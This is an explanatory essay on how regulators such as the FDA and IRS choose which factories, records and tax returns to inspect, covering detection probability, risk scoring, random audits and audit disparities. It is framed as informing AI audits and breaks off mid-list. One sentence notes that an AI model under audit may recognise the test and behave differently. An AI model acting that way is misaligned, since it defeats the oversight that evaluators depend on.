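# How inspectors choose what to examine, and what that means for designing AI audits

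## The choices an inspector has to make

An inspection is an outside check on whether an organisation does what its rules require. Governments inspect drug factories, banks and accounting firms, tax officers review returns, and in recent years outside evaluators have begun to examine the companies that build artificial intelligence. None of them can examine everything, so they judge the whole by a part, and the result depends on how they choose that part.

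Between 1 and 12 May 2023, three investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines sold in the United States, inspected an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory near Ahmedabad in India. The factory's work includes filling vials of injectable drugs, and staff record how they make and test each batch. The investigators reviewed batch records going back to 2021, but in twelve days three people can read only a fraction of more than two years of records.

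The fraction the inspectors examined was enough to show that workers who checked finished vials by eye had been altering their counts. FDA (2023) describes this in its list of observations. Each kind of defect (black particles, white particles, fibres, glass) had its own limit, and a batch that went over a limit had to be investigated. When a count was too high, the checkers crossed it out and moved some of the rejects to another category or dropped them. The FDA listed more than a dozen such batches. For another batch, nine checkers who had examined different trays all wrote down the same numbers because they had agreed what to record. The factory released batches to the US market based on these records. The warning letter that followed, FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 662868* (2023), quotes the motive, which was to "avoid a deviation and investigation" (a deviation is a formal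 report that something has gone outside the rules).

The limit on particles is a control, meaning a procedure or technical measure that should prevent or detect a failure. Intas, the auditee (the organisation under inspection), had documented the control, but the investigators found a control failure, which means that a control is absent, not followed or ineffective in ordinary operation, regardless of what is documented. The failure was hard to spot because a single crossed-out number looks like an honest correction, and an inspector would notice the nine identical sets of figures only by opening several of them side by side.

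### Four choices

The FDA acknowledges in its instructions to investigators, *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), that auditing every aspect of every factory at every visit is "not practical". Someone therefore has to decide which organisation to visit, when to go, how much notice to give, which records or systems to open, and how many.

Inspectors choose which organisation to examine from a list. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counted 5,953 sites making drugs for the US market at the end of September 2025, and 1,248 inspections in the twelve months before, or about one for every five sites. Such a list is called a sampling frame, and inspectors cannot select anything that is missing from it. The list can be incomplete. At a factory of the Indian company Wockhardt in 2013, FDA investigators found a product intended for the United States that the company had not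 told the agency about, as Gaffney (2013) reported in *Warning Letter to Wockhardt Details Extraordinary Failures, Efforts to Deceive FDA Inspectors*.

Timing can matter down to the day. Six months before the visit described above, the FDA inspected another Intas plant in the same area. On the first day, 22 November 2022, investigators found a truck about 150 metres from the plant, loaded with bags of shredded and hand-torn documents. According to FDA (2022), employees said that the material dated from that day and the day before. The truck was waiting for clearance to leave the industrial zone, so a team that arrived a week later would most likely have missed it. FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 652067* (2023) records that the scraps included weighing slips for drugs on the US market, and that an analyst admitted to investigators that he had not reported all of his test results.

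Once inside, the team has to decide what to examine. The FDA divides a drug factory into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory control. Under the FDA's 2017 instructions, a full inspection normally covers at least four of them and an abbreviated one at least two, and the quality system is always included. In a later webinar for manufacturers, FDA (2023) described the coverage as the quality system plus two or more others. Within each system, the investigators pick examples, such as the records of a few products, and generalise from those to everything the factory makes.

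How many examples inspectors can take depends largely on how many staff and days they have. Even a big team has too little of both to examine everything. At least eight FDA staff took part in an inspection of the drug maker Mylan's plant in Morgantown, West Virginia, from 19 March to 12 April 2018 (FDA, 2018), and they still had to sample.

### Scores, draws and surprise

People often speak of risk-based, random and unannounced inspection as if they were rival methods. They are answers to different questions.

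Risk-based selection means choosing the cases that a score or a judgement marks as most likely to fail, or as most harmful if they do. The FDA scores factories this way. In its example, a never-inspected plant making sterile drugs with a narrow margin between a useful and a harmful dose would rank above a well-known maker of over-the-counter tablets. A tip can also determine which plant is inspected. *America's Love for Cheap Drugs Has a Hidden Cost*, a Bloomberg investigation republished by SupplyChainBrain, describes how a tip brought three inspectors to Mylan's Morgantown plant in November 2016. They spent two weeks going through thousands of files with names like "lop" and "Medium", looking for unofficial tests that staff might have run. Mylan said the tests were part of development work and had nothing to do with products on sale.

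The reporters called those files "random" in the everyday sense of a jumble. Strictly, a random selection is a chance draw in which every item on the frame has a known, non-zero probability of being chosen. An inspector who pulls the nearest folder or tries to pick "a good mix" has not made a random selection.

Both of these are ways of choosing *what* to examine, whether organisations or the records inside them. Making an inspection unannounced concerns only *when* it happens, since it means the auditee does not learn the timing in advance. An agency can therefore combine these methods freely. It can choose a factory because its score is high, arrive without warning, and draw the batch records by lot. It can also pick a factory by lottery, give it two months' written notice, and let an experienced investigator choose the files.

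Inspectors often combine risk-based and random selection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies, picks most of the audits it reviews because it suspects a higher risk of error in the accounts. It picks the rest at random to keep the selection unpredictable. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, the audit firm has no opportunity to influence the choice.

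### How many records are enough?

For random draws there is an exact answer to how much an inspector gains by opening more files. Let p be the share of records that contain a failure and n the number of records drawn. Each draw comes up clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come up clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, meaning the chance of finding at least one failure, is what remains:

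1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 per cent of a factory's batch records hide a failure and an inspector draws 20, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The inspector therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 records. The formula does not include the size of the archive, and a sample of 59 works nearly as well in an archive of a hundred thousand records as in one of a thousand.

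A sample of a given size is more likely to catch a bad record in a small archive than in a large one with the same share of bad records. The inspector does not put records back after drawing them, so each clean record drawn raises the share of bad ones among the rest. If K of N records are bad and the inspector draws n, the detection probability is 1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If the factory has only 40 records and 2 are bad (still 5 per cent), drawing 20 gives 1 − (20 × 19)/(40 × 39), or 0.76 instead of 0.64. Drawing all 40 makes detection certain.

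These numbers depend on assumptions that are all hard to meet in a real inspection. The sample has to be drawn at random from a complete list. Gaffney reported that investigators at Wockhardt found about 75 unofficial batch records torn in half in a waste area, and that these records showed many batches had failed visual inspection, with glass particles among the defects. A random sample of the official files could not have included them.

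The formula also needs failures to be independent across the records drawn, so that finding one record clean doesn't change the chance that the next is clean. Inspectors can ensure this by drawing each record separately from the whole archive instead of opening whole folders. Failures may come in bunches, for example because one shift or one supervisor is behind them. If an inspector then reads 20 records as four folders of five, and each folder is either all good or all bad, the sample amounts to only four draws. With p at 5 per cent, the detection probability drops from 64 to 19 per cent. Bunching is quite normal, as with the Intas checkers who agreed on their figures together.

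The inspector also has to recognise a failure when looking at it. An inspector who spots a bad record only half the time in effect halves p, which lowers detection in the example above to 40 per cent. Inspectors can miss failures even when they examine every item. According to FDA, workers at the Ahmedabad factory visually inspected every vial in one batch twice, and a third full check then found 143 more vials with white particles.

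The failure may not appear in the record at all. At the plant with the truck, investigators recounted the bacterial colonies on laboratory plates that one analyst had already counted and a second had checked, and found more than the analysts had written down. One plate from the most critical filling area had growth on it, but the reported result was "Nil". FDA noted that the firm had reported no results over the action limit in areas of that grade since January 2020. An inspector could have sampled any number of those results without finding one over the limit, so detecting the problem required looking at the plates.

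### What the inspection is for

The best choice also depends on whether the inspector wants to find the worst cases, estimate how common failure is, or deter it.

Risk-based selection sends inspectors where the trouble probably is, which makes sense if they want to find the worst cases. But the better the targeting, the less anyone can learn from the results about everybody else. The FDA reports that in the year to September 2025, 18 per cent of drug inspections ended in its worst grade, "official action indicated". The figure was 21.6 per cent for sites in the United States and 8.0 per cent for those in China. Because the agency did not choose the sites at random, these figures don't show that 18 per cent of all factories would fail, or that American factories are worse than Chinese ones. In 2023 the FDA had told manufacturers that inspections typically find more than 90 to 95 per cent of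 them compliant. Perhaps factories have got worse since then, or the agency has got better at choosing which to visit. Only a random sample could separate the two explanations, but most of the visits would be to places where nothing is wrong.

Deterrence works even on auditees the inspector never visits, because it depends on how likely they think a visit is, how likely they think it is to uncover anything, and whether they expect the penalty to outweigh the gain from cutting corners. A factory that can work out that its risk score is low has little to fear from a well-targeted programme, because it can expect few visits.

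An argument at the FDA some years ago was about this choice, though neither side put it in these terms. Routine inspections of drug plants fell by 11 per cent in fiscal 2018, to 1,471. Scott Gottlieb, the commissioner at the time, said that what mattered was "whether we're targeting effectively", while Margaret Hamburg, a predecessor, thought it crucial at least to keep the numbers up, according to SupplyChainBrain. Gottlieb's answer is good if the aim is to find bad factories, but it does not address the factories that a targeted programme leaves alone, whose managers may notice that no inspector has come for years.

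### Preparation, real and staged

When auditees expect an inspection, some of what they do to get ready is preparation theatre, which is work that makes the organisation look good at the inspection without improving its ordinary operation. Examples include coaching staff in their answers and running a production line with unusual care only during the week of the inspection. Recalibrating a faulty balance or finishing an overdue investigation is a real improvement, even if the inspection was the only reason anyone did it. Some tasks can be either, such as writing a new procedure, which improves operations only if people keep following it after the inspectors leave. Checking what is different a month later shows whether the preparation was theatre.

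The same test applies to what a company promises afterwards. Intas told the FDA that it had disqualified the checkers and moved them to packaging, where their work would not fall under the manufacturing rules. The FDA replied that packaging falls under those rules too, and that retraining did not deal with the managers who had failed to act.

When firms fix real problems to prepare for an inspection, that is a benefit of inspecting, and FDA counts helping firms to improve among its programme's objectives. Preparation that is only for show lowers the failure rate in what the inspector sees but not elsewhere, so the detection formula gives false reassurance even when the sample is drawn at random. At its crudest, such preparation can become destruction of evidence. Gaffney recounts that when an investigator at Wockhardt asked about some unlabelled vials, an analyst began emptying them into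 the sink.

### Five kinds of inspection

Inspectors in different fields make these choices under very different conditions.

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of quality rules that medicine makers must follow by law. GMP inspectors visit factories and check their equipment, records and staff habits against those rules.

In a tax audit, officials check a taxpayer's return against accounts, receipts and reports from employers or banks. Tax authorities receive millions of returns, so they rely heavily on scores to choose which ones to audit. Some also audit a random sample to measure how much tax goes unpaid.

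Audit-firm inspectors reopen the working papers of finished company audits and assess whether the auditors did enough to support their opinion. The PCAOB generally inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, so a firm knows roughly when it will be inspected.

Bank supervisors check whether banks hold enough capital and control their risks, using regular reports, on-site examinations and stress tests that simulate a crisis. Much of this follows a published schedule, which lets a bank prepare to look its best on the day it is assessed.

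An AI audit examines an AI model or the safety procedures of the company behind it. In the most closely watched cases, that company is a frontier AI developer, which builds the most capable general-purpose models. Like other inspectors, the auditor must choose which records and systems to examine. The auditor also faces a complication that doesn't arise in a drug factory, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently as a result.

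## Selecting by risk score: drug factories and tax returns

A risk score is a number that an agency calculates for every auditee so that it can rank them and examine the highest-scoring first. The FDA has scored drug factories since 2005, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, has scored tax returns since 1969. The FDA has a few thousand factories to rank and knows a good deal about most of them, while the IRS has about 150 million individual returns a year and much of what it knows about each one is what the taxpayer reported.

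### From a calendar to a ranking

Before the FDA used risk scores, it mostly scheduled inspections by the calendar. US law required it to inspect domestic drug factories every two years but set no interval for factories abroad. Janet Woodcock, then head of the agency's drug centre, told Congress in *Securing the U.S. Drug Supply Chain* (2019) that this stopped working because manufacturing had moved abroad. By August 2019, only 28 per cent of the sites making active ingredients for the US market were in the United States, as were 47 per cent of the sites making finished drugs. Under the two-year rule, inspectors kept returning to American plants, whatever the plants' records, while many foreign plants went uninspected.

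In July 2016 the FDA's list still included 965 foreign sites that it had never inspected. Over the next three years it inspected 495 of them. Another 52 refused inspection, 37 were in places the investigators could not travel to, and 22 had shipped no drugs. The FDA removed the remaining 359 because they had closed, did not supply the United States or had registered by mistake, so a sampling frame can evidently include too many sites as well as too few.

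The FDA began ranking sites in fiscal year 2005, and in 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a "risk-based schedule" for both domestic and foreign sites. In 2017, according to FDA (2018), 5,063 sites were subject to routine inspection, 3,025 of them abroad. The agency carried out 1,453 inspections that year, enough to reach at most 29 per cent of the sites, so a site's rank mattered a great deal.

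### How the FDA's model works

The agency calls its ranking tool the Site Selection Model. It describes the tool in an internal policy, MAPP 5014.1, whose current version is FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023). (CDER is the drug centre that Woodcock ran.)

The model starts from a catalogue of sites that commercially make medicines for people, or the active ingredients or intermediate materials that go into them. The catalogue excludes large-scale compounding pharmacies and medical gas producers, which have separate selection processes, and makers of inactive ingredients and of drugs for clinical trials, which the FDA inspects only when it sees a need.

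Staff then correct errors in the data and calculate a score for each site. Several factors reflect how likely the site is to break the rules: its record at past FDA inspections, the findings of foreign regulators that the FDA trusts, the time since the last inspection, and "hazard signals" such as recalls and reports of quality problems. Others relate more to how much harm a failure would do. A plant scores higher if it makes sterile products. It also scores higher if it makes a wide range of products, because more patients will then encounter its drugs. The type of site matters too, since a manufacturer carries more risk than a firm that only packages. The FDA bases each factor on data, its experts' judgement or both, and does not publish the weights it uses.

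Because of the time factor, a low-risk factory that hasn't been inspected recently rises in the ranking every year until inspectors visit, then drops back. Woodcock reported that between December 2011 and June 2019, the median gap between inspections was 2.1 years for sites rated high-risk on product, type of site and patient exposure alone. That is close to the old legal interval, but it applied roughly equally in every country.

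Staff adjust the ranked list before anyone travels. They remove sites whose last inspection ended in the worst grade, because enforcement staff decide when to return to those, and also sites on import alert, which lets the agency stop a plant's drugs at the border. Any site that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list whatever its score. The drug centre then passes the list to the office that employs the investigators, and the number of sites on it depends on how many that office can handle. The office can ask to drop a site, for instance because the owner claims that it no longer makes drugs for the United States. The drug centre has to confirm the claim first, which is sensible after cases like Wockhardt's undisclosed product.

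The drug centre and the inspection office review the factors, weights and method once a year. Analysts test whether the factors correlate with certain outcomes, and a steering committee approves any changes.

The main change in 2023 was that the FDA began to consider the compliance record of the country or region where a site is located, as Congress had told it to do (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA issues revised site selection model tying surveillance inspections to location*). The original policy, FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), aimed in part to inspect sites of equivalent risk equally often "regardless of geography". The 2023 version keeps that goal for different types of product but no longer mentions geography. A country's record is useful when the FDA knows little about a plant. Using it is harder to justify when the plant has a long clean record of its own,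 and how much it counts in that case depends on the unpublished weights.

The revision also affected the patient exposure factor, which was already on the 2018 list. The FDA can now measure it with data that manufacturers submit under a 2020 law.

### How the IRS ranks tax returns

The traditional IRS score is the Discriminant Index Function, or DIF. Discriminant analysis starts from returns that examiners have already audited and sorts them into those with a significant error and those without. It then looks for the weighted sum of the entries on the return that best separates the two groups:

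score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is an item on the return, such as income or a deduction, and each w is that item's weight. The IRS uses the weights to score new returns, and a higher score means an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. The actual formula is secret. The training data come from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers under the National Research Program, which the IRS runs to measure compliance.

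The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reviewed these methods and their successors in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). DIF accounted for about 29 per cent of the field audits that the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed closed in fiscal year 2023. Other returns reach auditors through simple rules, tips and separate programmes.

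A high DIF score does not show what is wrong with a return. For decades, employees called classifiers read the high-scoring returns and decided which entries to question, if any, and what kind of examiner should question them. When the IRS gave the same pool of returns to different classifiers, it got different results.

For individual returns, the IRS now uses a machine-learning model to do this job. Its developers train it on nearly all the individual returns for a given tax year, without using any audit results. The model predicts the amount on each line from the rest of the return, and the further the reported amount is from the prediction, the higher the line's risk score. The examiner is given the three most suspicious issues and can drop them or add others. The change let the IRS move 14 classifiers to auditing, which it estimated would add about $26 million a year in tax assessments.

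Since 2021 the IRS has used a similar model to look for anomalies in the returns of corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million and pick cases for new examiners. Human reviewers, called classifiers, still review the returns it flags, but they don't see its scores, so a high score can't sway their reading. A third model ranks very large partnerships. The IRS counted 1,617 potential ones for tax year 2021, and by April 2024 it had selected 82 that the model rated high-risk, with average assets of more than $10 billion.

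### What counts as a successful audit

The IRS judges its selection methods largely by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the tax. A high rate suggests examiners are spending their time on taxpayers who did nothing wrong. Nearly half of the corporate audits chosen with an older scoring system between 2015 and 2018 ended with no change.

But the no-change rate can conflict with other measures. In a pilot, audits of individual returns selected by a new model brought in more dollars per hour than audits selected by the existing method, and also had a higher no-change rate. A good model can produce both results if it selects large, complicated cases. More of those audits will find nothing to change, but the errors they do find will be larger. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model when TIGTA reported.

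TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS could not show whether the models it was using did better than the methods they replaced. Before introducing them, the IRS had tested the models for individual returns in pilots that used random sampling, and had checked the corporate model against old audit results. But it had no process for measuring their performance afterwards. The IRS agreed to set one up, subject to staffing.

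Comparing selection methods was already difficult a generation ago. *IRS' Return Selection Process* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered 1.1 million face-to-face audits of returns from 1992 to 1994. DIF had supplied 59 per cent of them. Audits from other sources had lower no-change rates and led examiners to recommend more extra tax. That was to be expected, because the IRS was supposed to use other sources only where they looked more promising than DIF. The IRS also collected a larger share of the extra tax recommended in DIF audits, an estimated 57 per cent against 35 per cent in the others. GAO warned against concluding that either group was better, partly because nobody had good data on how audits affect the honesty of other taxpayers.

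Another problem is that when a taxpayer doesn't answer its letters, the IRS generally disallows the claim and closes the audit as a change. These audits count as successes in the statistics, although nobody has established that the claims were wrong. GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024) pointed out that the division handling these audits uses past results to plan new ones. It could therefore drift towards auditing the kinds of people who tend not to reply, such as those who move often. The IRS accepted GAO's recommendation to calculate the rate without these cases.

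### Learning only from inspected cases

An agency finds out whether a factory or a taxpayer broke the rules only if it looks. If it trains a risk score on its past inspections, the data contain outcomes only for the cases that earlier scores or inspectors flagged as suspicious. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose inspectors have visited 200 sterile plants and found serious failures in 40, and have visited five tablet plants and found none. A model fitted to these results will rate tablet plants as safe, and inspectors who follow it will go back to the sterile ones. But five clean visits are weak evidence. If 45 per cent of tablet plants were failing, five chosen at random would all pass about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Each further round of inspections adds data on sterile plants and almost none on tablet plants, so a wrong rating can last for years.

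The FDA's annual review is vulnerable to this problem because analysts can compare risk factors with outcomes only at inspected sites. The factor for country records has the same weakness. If the agency picks the worst-looking plants in a country, the country's record will make its plants look worse than they are on average. The model's time factor helps by eventually bringing inspectors to low-scoring sites, and its rule on never-inspected sites helps by sending them to the places the agency knows least about.

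DIF largely avoids the problem because the IRS trains it on random audits. The newer tax models avoid it by using no audit results and flagging unusual returns instead. But an unusual return may be correct, and a common form of cheating will look normal. For example, if most people in a trade leave out their cash income, the model won't flag returns for omitting it.

TIGTA wanted the IRS to feed audit results back into these models. One suggestion was to stop recommending any issue that is consistently unproductive. This would save time, but once examiners stop checking an issue, the agency will no longer notice if taxpayers start to abuse it. Following an earlier GAO report, the IRS has begun reviewing a sample of the large partnership returns in which the model found no risk. This is a better approach because it lets the agency learn directly what the score misses, and any inspector who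 relies on scores could do the same.

### What the score aims at, and who pays for it

Even when a model has perfect data, who gets audited depends on what it is built to predict. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested this with real tax data in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*. They had noticed that in the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax rose with income, and the amounts were largest at the top. But in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than everyone else except people earning nearly $1 million.

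The researchers used about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014, which gave the true result for each return whether or not the IRS would have suspected it. They trained several models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked the taxpayers in the test set and selected the top 0.644 per cent, the average audit rate in those years. Some models predicted whether a return understated the tax by more than $200, and others predicted the size of the understatement. The researchers also calculated what a selector who knew every true result would have achieved. The table gives yearly figures scaled up to the whole country.

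| Model | What it predicts | Extra tax found | No-change rate | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis (similar to DIF) | Whether the return is wrong | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether the return is wrong | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much tax is missing | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| All-knowing selector | Nothing to predict | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

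A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up patterns that a weighted sum cannot. When it predicted whether a return was wrong, it was right far more often than the older method but found half as much money. Its no-change rate was low because it concentrated on people with low and middle incomes, whose errors are easier to predict. It selected nobody in the top fifth of earners. When the same type of model predicted the missing amount, audits moved towards high earners and the money found more than tripled, though nearly a quarter of the audits found nothing. An agency that managed its auditors by the no-change rate alone would choose the model that found the least money of the three.

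Black and colleagues also tried standard techniques for making algorithms fair, which force a model to treat income groups alike in some respect. One technique cut the extra tax found from about $3 billion to $0.7 billion and still selected too few top earners. Changing what the model predicted worked much better than adding these constraints to a model that predicted the wrong thing.

The budget also affects who gets audited. The IRS audits most low earners by post and is more likely to send an examiner to see high earners, so an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. Postal audits also bring in money when taxpayers don't reply. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 per cent of postal audits ended in a finding of non-compliance because the taxpayer didn't reply, the letter never arrived or the reply was insufficient. When Black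 and colleagues set their models' budget at $125 million, the estimated average spent on audits in those years, and selected for the best return per dollar, nearly all the audits fell on people with lower incomes.

The researchers did not have the IRS's models, so their results don't prove why the agency chose as it did. The random audits also miss some evasion by the rich, so the true mismatch may well be larger than they found.

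### Race and the tax credit

A related group of researchers from Stanford, the Treasury and other institutions asked whether audits fall more heavily on Black taxpayers (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*). Because the IRS does not record race, they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They applied this method to 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits.

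Guesses about taxpayers' race can mislead, so the researchers calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it. They checked whether the methods erred in those directions using about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they could match to North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their race. By these two methods, the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

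Most of the gap came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that explains only part of the difference. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

To find out why, the researchers used random audits of claimants to simulate different selection rules. They kept the share of claimants audited at its actual level of 1.45 per cent and changed only the criterion for selecting them. The figures below come from the more conservative of their two methods.

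| How the rule picks claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A rule aimed at wrongly claimed credits comes close to reproducing what the IRS did, while a rule aimed at all unpaid tax reverses the gap. The two rules find different mistakes. Credits depend heavily on children, and the law on who may claim a child is complicated, especially for unmarried parents. Black claimants make this kind of error more often. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and few of these people are Black. Their underpayments can be larger because a credit can only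 be overclaimed up to its maximum, which was $6,143 in 2014, while the amount of income someone can hide has no limit.

The IRS had a practical reason to target credit errors rather than all unpaid tax. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, so targeting all unpaid tax would have raised the cost of these audits almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues also give a political reason for the credit's high audit rate, tracing it to a 1997 deal in which Congress kept funding the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. A racial gap could arise without anyone intending it, and removing race from the inputs did not prevent it.

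In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then IRS commissioner, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than one would expect from their share of the population. A year later Werfel said the IRS had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of audits focused on the credit and had changed how it selected them, Fortune (2024) reported.

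The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and its researchers also found that these records were more often incomplete for Black taxpayers. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes the incomplete records and outdated models as causes of the disparity. The IRS had introduced a new risk score for the credit by then, but the subcommittee could not yet tell whether it had narrowed the disparity.

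### Should the scoring policy be public?

The FDA publishes its risk factors, but the IRS does not disclose most of its own. Each agency's choice makes more sense given what an auditee could do with the information.

A factory manager who reads MAPP 5014.1 can make a decent guess about when the FDA will next inspect the plant, because the manager knows its products, inspection record, recalls and date of last inspection. The manager doesn't know the weights, the scores of other plants or how many sites the FDA can reach that year. Still, a maker of ordinary tablets that passed an inspection last spring can expect to go some years without another, unlike a maker of sterile injections with a recent recall.

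People in the industry could guess much of this before the FDA published the full list, so secrecy mainly kept the policy from people who could not afford consultants. Lachman Consultants (2017), a firm that advises drug makers, noted that the agency had disclosed only four broad headings: product, process, facility and knowledge. When the full list came out, Lachman Consultants (2018) wrote that it clarified what "many of us had surmised".

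Letting auditees know a risk factor does harm only if they can easily change it without behaving better. A drug plant can't switch from injections to tablets just to avoid an inspection, and if it improves its inspection record, that is what the FDA wants. But hazard signals include problems that manufacturers report themselves, so a firm can avoid raising its score by keeping quiet about a defect. Tax returns are much easier to adjust. Someone who knew what size of deduction triggers an audit could claim slightly less. For this reason, the IRS did not let Elzayn and colleagues disclose details that would help taxpayers manipulate their risk, and TIGTA blacked out large parts of its report.

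The FDA said it released its policy in 2018 for the sake of transparency. The stronger argument for publishing is that outsiders find errors that an agency has overlooked or does not want to look for. Elzayn and colleagues could link the racial gap to the choice of target partly because government documents had already disclosed that the main selection programme looked for ineligible credit claims. GAO, which had access to the same programme, found that some of its risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001. Anyone who compares the two versions of the FDA's policy can see that the commitment on geography has been removed.

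Agencies could therefore publish what a score is meant to find, the factors that auditees can't easily manipulate, and the results for different groups, while keeping the weights and cut-offs secret. This carries some risk, because anyone who learned that the IRS was mostly looking for credit errors could also conclude that hidden business income was fairly safe. But the real fault was the IRS's lopsided focus on credit errors, which secrecy helped to prolong.

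Firms with low risk scores can guess that they are safe from inspection even if they don't know how the score is weighted, so to keep them alert, inspectors need to give every firm some chance of a visit.

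## Selecting at random: what it measures and how it deters

Random selection keeps auditees with low risk scores alert, and it lets an agency measure how common failure is among people it would not otherwise have suspected. The IRS has used random audits for measurement for decades, so tax is the best place to see how they work and what they cost.

### The National Research Program

The IRS's earlier programme of random audits ended amid cost overruns and complaints that it was intrusive, according to Laffie's *National Research Program*. Its last detailed study dated from the late 1980s, so the agency was working with old information. The National Research Program (NRP) replaced it, starting with about 47,000 individual returns for tax year 2001, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*. To spare taxpayers, IRS staff gathered what they could from the agency's own files and third parties before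 deciding whether a return needed an audit. This helped less than the IRS had hoped, as staff accepted only 5.5 per cent of the returns as accurate and sent nearly 90 per cent to face-to-face audits.

The IRS has drawn a new sample every year since 2006. By the time Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, described the programme, it covered about 15,000 returns a year and was shrinking. The sample is stratified, which means that the IRS first divides taxpayers into groups by income, credits claimed and other features, then draws returns at random within each group. It can therefore audit a larger share of a small but important group, such as people with very high incomes, and correct for this afterwards. If it audits one return in 100 in one group and one in 10,000 in another, each audited return stands for 100 returns in the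 first group and 10,000 in the second. With N_h returns in group h and an average error of y_h among those audited, the estimated average for all taxpayers is:

(N₁y₁ + N₂y₂ + … + N_H y_H) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_H)

NRP examiners check almost every line of a return, while ordinary audits focus on a few issues. The extra work is necessary because examiners who looked only where they already suspected a problem would miss unexpected ones.

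A sample of 15,000 is much larger than the IRS would need to estimate a single rate. US government guidance from 2018 asked agencies to estimate their rate of improper payments to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. For a simple random sample, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the sample size, so about 1,070 cases are enough even when p is 50 per cent, which requires the largest sample. The IRS needs more cases because it wants separate results for many kinds of taxpayer. It also wants to know how much tax is missing, and that amount varies far more from one return to the next than a yes-or-no answer does.

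These audits are expensive. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites an average cost of $6,418 for a face-to-face audit and $564 for one by post. At the face-to-face price, 15,000 audits a year would cost about $96 million, and the actual cost is probably higher because NRP audits are so thorough. IRS researchers noted in a conference abstract published by the Tax Policy Center (2022) that a fairly large share of these audits lead to little or no change in the tax. They also take up time that examiners could spend auditing people who look suspicious.

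### What the IRS learns from the sample

Besides supplying the training data for DIF, the NRP is the basis for the IRS's estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that taxpayers owed $3.3 trillion a year and failed to pay $496 billion of it on time, according to GAO. Late payments and enforcement brought in $68 billion, leaving $428 billion uncollected.

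The IRS conducts far more ordinary audits than random ones, but it does not use the ordinary audits to estimate how much income individuals misreport, because they cover people it already suspected. A working group on the design of the National Research Program (NRP) did recommend supplementing the program's random sample with ordinary audits. In *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias*, Roy, Collins and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for the way the IRS had chosen the ordinary audits.

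Random selection doesn't correct for errors that examiners miss. The IRS therefore applies a statistical correction that nearly doubles the estimated tax gap, so much of the estimate comes from a model rather than from detected errors. Tax Notes' *TIGTA Recommends IRS Revamp Its Tax Gap Calculations* reports that Treasury inspectors criticised the IRS for not giving separate estimates for the informal economy and offshore evasion. Examiners can struggle to find either kind of income, however the IRS selects returns.

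### Collecting and measuring with the same audits

The IRS runs its random audits and its targeted audits as separate programmes. Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, asked whether a single set of audits could do both jobs. In this problem, which they call "optimize-and-estimate", the agency must pick a batch of returns each year that brings in as much tax as possible and also gives an unbiased estimate of the average error across all returns. An unbiased estimate would be right on average over many draws, though any single one may be off.

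Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. A model trained on past audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. Henderson and colleagues used a random forest.
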